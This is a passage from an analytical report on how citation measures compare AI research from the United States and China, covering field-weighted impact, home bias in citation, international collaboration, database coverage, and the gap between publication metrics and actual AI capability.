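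The United States still leads in citations to papers in top journals, but China has nearly closed the gap, at least in total citations. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) cites data from the Nature Index, which tracks papers in selected journals. The United States had 42.9% of these citations in 2024 and China 40.2%. In 2020 the United States had about twice as many as China, 302,200 to 144,800. China passed the European Union in 2021. The same article reports that China produced 273,900 AI papers in 2024, more than eleven times the Digital Science count, so the two sources' citation shares cover very different sets of papers.

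### The 100 most cited papers

Stanford HAI also reports each country's papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of each year, using full counting.

| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American lead shrank from 31 papers to five, mostly because the number of American papers fell. Companies had 17 papers on the list in 2021 and six in 2024, so part of that fall may be due to American companies publishing less of their best work. A lead of five papers is small enough to reverse as the 2024 papers collect more citations.

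Hong Kong, which the Index counts separately, had 15 papers on the 2024 list. If at least six of them had no author in mainland China, adding Hong Kong to China's total would put China ahead of the United States. Australia had 14 papers, up from two the year before, followed by the United Kingdom with nine, Germany with eight, Switzerland with seven and Singapore with six. India had four, despite publishing more AI papers than the United States in the same data.

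Counting authors instead of papers gives the United States a far larger lead. Times Higher Education's *UK science ‘smashed‘ by US and China in priority areas* (2023) describes a study by Paul Nightingale and James Phillips of the 100 most cited AI papers for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Of the papers' authors, 71% were in the United States, 11% in China and nearly 8% in the United Kingdom. The British position depended largely on one company, Google DeepMind. Without its papers, the British share fell to 1.9%, behind France at 4.9% and Germany at 4.2%.

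### Which measures put China ahead

China leads on most measures that rise with the number of papers, while the United States leads on most measures of citations relative to output. Europe is close to China in citation share and to the United States in citations relative to output, but Hung's figures for the European Union are much lower.

| Measure | Source | Years | China | United States | Europe | Ahead: China or US |
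|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations | Stanford HAI | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 19.5% | China |
| Share of the world's top 10% of papers | ETO | 2019–2024 | 33% | 24% | – | China |
| Share of high-impact papers, selected countries | Hung | 2025 | about 48% | 13–14% | 13–14% | China |
| High-impact share ÷ paper share | Hung | 2025 | about 1.3 | below 1 | below 1 | China |
| Share of citations, top journals | Yicai | 2024 | 40.2% | 42.9% | – | US |
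| Papers among the 100 most cited | Stanford HAI | 2024 | 41 | 46 | – | US |
| Own papers in the top 10% | ETO | 2019–2024 | 13.0% | 16.4% | – | US |
| Citations per paper | ETO | 2019–2024 | 22.3 | 33.9 | – | US |
| Citation share ÷ paper share | Stanford HAI | 2024 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | US |

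## Why citation measures disagree and what they leave out

### Corpus and counting rule

CSET and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) disagree about which country leads in machine learning. Both counted papers from 2018 to 2022 in the top 10% by citations. ASPI found that China had more of these papers than the United States in machine learning and about as many in natural language processing. CSET applied a similar method to its own data and found the United States ahead in both. The two analyses differed in four ways:

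| | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Six merged sources, including arXiv and a Chinese-language database | Web of Science |
| Choice of papers | Automatic classification by field of study | Keyword searches of titles and abstracts |
| Counting rule | Full counting | Fractional counting by author |
| Basis for the top 10% | All papers in the same subject field | Papers that the keyword searches found |

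All four differences applied at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most. The choice of corpus probably helped the United States in CSET's results. ASPI (2024) uses journal and conference papers, while CSET also includes preprints, which private AI labs often use to announce their latest work. CSET gives the example of an OpenAI preprint that was among the most highly cited AI papers of 2019.

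Full counting also helped the United States slightly. In CSET's data for 2021, China had about 1.65 times as many highly cited AI papers as the United States. Giving each country half the credit for their joint papers would raise that ratio to about 1.75.

The mix of topics in a corpus also affects how countries compare. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, from CSET, reports that China's output of AI papers passed America's in 2018. China passed America in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not done so in natural language processing. A corpus with a lot of computer vision therefore favours China.

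*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, uses a much larger corpus of 5.4 million papers from 2000 to 2021. It assigns each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. By this count, the United States produced 25% of AI papers and China 18%, although Scopus data show China ahead in annual output since the mid-2000s. American papers averaged 5.4 citations in their first two years and Chinese papers 2.3. That ratio of 2.4 is higher than the 1.5 in ETO's data, partly because the study covers an earlier period.

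### Outliers

FWCI is an average, so one extraordinary paper can dominate it. The three-paper example from the first section has an FWCI of 0.83. Adding a fourth paper, with 300 citations against 6 expected, gives

**(2.0 + 0.5 + 0.0 + 50) / 4 = 13.1**

In a set of four papers, one heavily cited paper can raise the average citation impact even though the other three are no better than before. The percentage of highly cited papers is much less sensitive to such outliers. If only one of the four papers passes the threshold, the result is 25%, whether that paper has 300 citations or 3,000.

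Outliers have less effect in larger sets, but they can still matter for small countries. Switzerland's FWCI of 2.71 for 2011–2015 came from about 1,700 papers. One paper with 500 times its expected citations would account for 0.3 of that score. In a country with 40,000 papers, the same paper would add just over 0.01. The United States benefits instead from having more of the world's most cited papers than any other country.

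Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022), in *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, object to FWCI and similar measures because the average is a poor baseline for skewed data and a journal's subject category may not fit the papers in it. They instead took all 2,041,287 articles, reviews and letters from 2019 in Web of Science and found that a paper needed 38 citations to be in the top 1%. By this test, 1.67% of Chinese papers and 1.62% of American papers qualified, but the difference was not statistically significant. The US National Science Board, which adjusts for field, had shown the United States well ahead in data up to 2016.

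David Campbell of the research-analytics company Science-Metrix pointed out a serious weakness in Wagner and colleagues' method. It doesn't adjust for field, so a country scores higher if it specialises in fields where papers attract many citations. They replied that leaving out the adjustment may give a better indication of national standing. However, it also brings back the problem that FWCI was designed to solve.

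Analysts can avoid both problems by ranking papers within their own field and year. The Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 statement of ten principles for research metrics, recommends percentiles as the most robust way to adjust for field. But percentiles discard information, since a paper just inside the top 10% counts as much as the most cited paper.

### Domestic citation

CSET found that 35% of the citations to China's highly cited AI papers came from outside China, so the other 65% were domestic. A large research community will cite itself often even if nobody prefers domestic work. If a quarter of all AI papers come from China, as in ETO's data, citing at random would make about 25% of citations to Chinese papers domestic. The 65% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that Chinese researchers inflate their country's standing by citing each other, as some critics conclude.

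Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 scientific fields. They measured each country's home bias as the domestic share of its citations minus its share of the world's papers. The last column below instead shows the first share divided by the second.

| Country | Domestic share of citations | Expected share | Home bias (percentage points) | Actual ÷ expected |
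|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |

China had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, and its bias grew over the period. To correct for this, Qiu and colleagues scaled each country's domestic citations down to the expected level. China then fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and its citations per paper fell from 39.7 to 23.0. The same formula lowers the American figure from 71.4 to about 60, so the ratio of the American average to China's rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

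Deng, Ma and Liu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026). They built a network of more than 44 million Web of Science papers and shuffled the citations at random, keeping the publication years and each paper's number of references and citations the same. They then divided the actual domestic share of citations by the share in the shuffled network. The ratio was above 1 for all five countries they compared, but China's was relatively low and had been falling.

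Part of the disagreement comes from using a ratio instead of a difference. If a country's expected share rises from 10% to 25% while its actual share rises from 40% to 60%, the difference grows from 30 to 35 points, but the ratio falls from 4 to 2.4. Using a ratio also explains why China stands out less against India in the last column of the table, but it doesn't explain everything, since China's ratio there is still twice America's.

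The benchmarks differ as well. The overall figures in *Paper tiger?* use China's share of papers across the whole period, but many of the citing papers appeared late in it, when that share was higher, so the expected share is probably too low. Shuffling within publication years avoids this problem, but Deng and colleagues did not control for field. Some of the bias they found may therefore come from countries specialising in certain subjects, since a country that leads a subject has good reason to cite its own work.

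Neither study measured AI separately. Applying the correction from *Paper tiger?* to CSET's figure, with an expected domestic share of 25%, would remove 40 of every 100 citations to China's top AI papers. That is best read as an upper limit, because the correction counts every domestic citation above the expected share as undeserved.

Foreign researchers may also cite Chinese work too little, which would make the domestic share of its citations look high even if Chinese researchers had no bias. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2023), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, examined 78,541 papers by 751 leading chemists based outside the United States. After matching papers on observable quality, they found that American researchers were 28% less likely to cite the Chinese ones. The gap was half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, and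 it disappeared when the American researchers had Chinese names. There was no similar gap for chemists with Chinese names working outside China, which suggests that professional networks matter more than ethnic prejudice.

Another study, described in Asia Times, did find bias against Chinese authors. It found that the bias fell by 16% when the lead author had a US affiliation, and it recommended leaving surnames out of citations.

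If all foreign researchers under-cited Chinese AI papers by 28%, correcting for this would raise the 35 foreign citations in every 100 to about 49. China's total would grow by 14%, and the domestic share would fall from 65% to 57%. This adjustment would offset some, but not most, of the correction for home bias.

China's growth also affects other countries' scores. Chinese papers add to other countries' citations, but they also raise the expected counts. According to *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point* (2018), a country gains if the first effect is larger. The same study found that Chinese papers cited work from the leading scientific countries especially often, so those countries are the most likely to gain.

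### International collaboration

CSET found that across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33% of China's internationally co-authored papers were at or above the 90th percentile for citations, compared with 10% of its purely domestic papers. The domestic papers therefore reached that threshold about as often as the world average.

Suppose a fifth of China's papers are written jointly with researchers in other countries. Under full counting, which gives China full credit for each joint paper, 14.6% of its output is then highly cited (0.2 × 33% for joint papers + 0.8 × 10% for the rest). If China gets half the credit for each joint paper, the figure is 12.6%. Full counting also benefits the United States, but the gap in highly cited rates between joint and other papers was largest for China.

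AI papers show a similar pattern. AlShebli and colleagues compared matched papers and found that joint work between China and the United States had more impact than work that either did without the other. Matching can't fully separate the effect of collaboration from the strength of the researchers who collaborate, though. Across all fields, Wagner and colleagues found that adding a partner from a second of three blocs (China, the United States and the European Union) nearly doubled the rate at which papers reached the top 1%, and that the rate about doubled again for papers from all three.

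In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) excluded joint papers and compared those written entirely in China with those written entirely in the United States. China produced more AI papers but was behind on their quality measures, which included citations after two and five years and papers at leading conferences. Excluding joint papers makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out some of both countries' best work.

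### Coverage and timing

Most databases cover English-language research best. CSET's figures leave out papers without an English title or abstract, and Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that the underlying sources also lack many Chinese journals. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that the centre added a Chinese-language database to its corpus for this reason. Leaving out such papers may raise China's average, but it also removes their citations to other Chinese papers.

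Preprints matter more in AI than in many fields. Stanford HAI counted about 62,500 AI publications in preprint repositories in 2024, out of roughly 258,000. A study that leaves out preprints will miss work that companies never submit to a journal or conference, and companies produce a larger share of American AI papers than of Chinese ones.

OpenAlex also lists an author's institution for only about 51% of AI papers, according to Hung. Among those papers, China's share for 2025 was 36% and America's was 12%. For the two countries to be level overall, America's share of the remaining papers would have to be about 25 percentage points higher than China's. That seems unlikely, so China's lead in output is probably real, but smaller gaps between countries are much less certain.

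Every citation measure is less reliable for recent papers, which have had little time to be cited. Waiting three or four years helps, but in AI the results would then describe an earlier generation of research.

### Incentives to collect citations

Citations affect careers and funding, which gives researchers a reason to collect them. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research on Italy, where national policies based on citation metrics led to an abnormal rise in domestic citation. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu and colleagues found that domestic citations in countries with a strong home bias were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. This would be expected if some authors cite colleagues, editors or senior figures as a favour, but the evidence is indirect, and the study doesn't try to separate the possible causes.

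Researchers can also buy citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations from a company. This shows that a market exists, but not how large it is or which countries' AI papers benefit. Citation rings, whose members agree to cite one another, are hard to distinguish from small specialist communities.

Payments and citation rings probably distort comparisons between individuals more than those between large countries. Fifty extra citations can greatly improve a junior researcher's record, but they would add only 0.0001 to the average citations per paper of a country with 460,000 papers. A national policy that changes how thousands of researchers cite could have a much larger effect.

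### From citations to quality

A citation shows that a later author found a paper worth mentioning, whether for an original idea, a useful dataset, a convenient survey or a well-known error. Hung therefore treats citations as a measure of influence and notes that they do not directly measure rigour, novelty or reproducibility.

Measures of originality can compare countries differently than citations do. AlShebli and colleagues measured how unusual the combinations of journals in a paper's references were, and how unusual its combinations of keywords were. The average Chinese AI paper was at least comparable to the average American one on the first measure over two decades, but the United States stayed ahead on the second. Yet the United States had 44% of the top 1% of papers by citations, and China had 11%. Citations reflect more than originality, although an unusual combination doesn't necessarily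 produce a good idea.

Deng and colleagues used a measure of disruption, which asks whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it builds on. For a paper and one of its references, it is

**d = (a − b) / (a + b + c)**

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the reference. If these are 60, 20 and 20, the result is 0.4. Averaged over a paper's references, this shows how far the paper has displaced earlier work. Across all fields, Chinese papers were catching up with Western ones on this measure. They were still behind on a related measure of whether a paper keeps its foundational status as others build on it. Both depend on citations, so they don't escape the problems of coverage.

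The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which researchers and publishers issued in 2013, advises against using a journal's impact factor to judge individual papers. FWCI avoids this problem because it counts each paper's own citations. The criticism applies more to rankings based on how often a country publishes in top journals.

### From quality to AI capability

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or about 92%, in a list that Stanford HAI took from the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 came from universities, and companies produced only six. That count excludes papers that companies wrote with universities, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Google alone contributed to seven papers on the list, and Microsoft to five.

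Citation measures also leave out methods that companies keep secret, however much those methods improve a model. The leading companies publish little about their best systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

This probably makes citation measures understate American capability more than Chinese capability. The United States produced 50 of the notable models in 2025 and China produced 30, although China had the larger share of AI papers and citations. Hung cites research by Jurowetzki and colleagues showing that academics with more citations are more likely to move to technology companies, and that their work becomes less novel and less influential after the move. When a company hires such a researcher,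 a country's citations may fall even as its AI industry gets stronger.

Organisations that publish these comparisons express similar reservations. CSET treats research as one input to innovation and also looks at patents, investment and companies' capabilities. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* says that the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research, not its current level of technology, and that the data is a guide to its future technology. That is plausible where companies build on published science, but less certain in AI, where progress also depends on computing power and unpublished methods.

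### The case for using citations

Unlike the alternatives, citations are public, go back decades, and reflect the choices of many thousands of researchers instead of one panel. Anyone with access to the data can repeat a calculation under different rules, which is how the disagreement between CSET and ASPI became known.

Other indicators have similar problems. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%, but American patents account for more than half of all citations to AI patents since 2010, according to Stanford HAI. Patents also tend strongly to cite other patents from the same country. Counts of notable models come closer to measuring capability, but they depend on Epoch AI's judgement of what is notable, and most countries have too few models for a meaningful comparison.

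The Leiden Manifesto says that metrics should support expert judgement, not replace it. No panel could read the roughly 460,000 AI papers that China published between 2019 and 2024, but experts could assess a random sample from each country without knowing where the papers came from.
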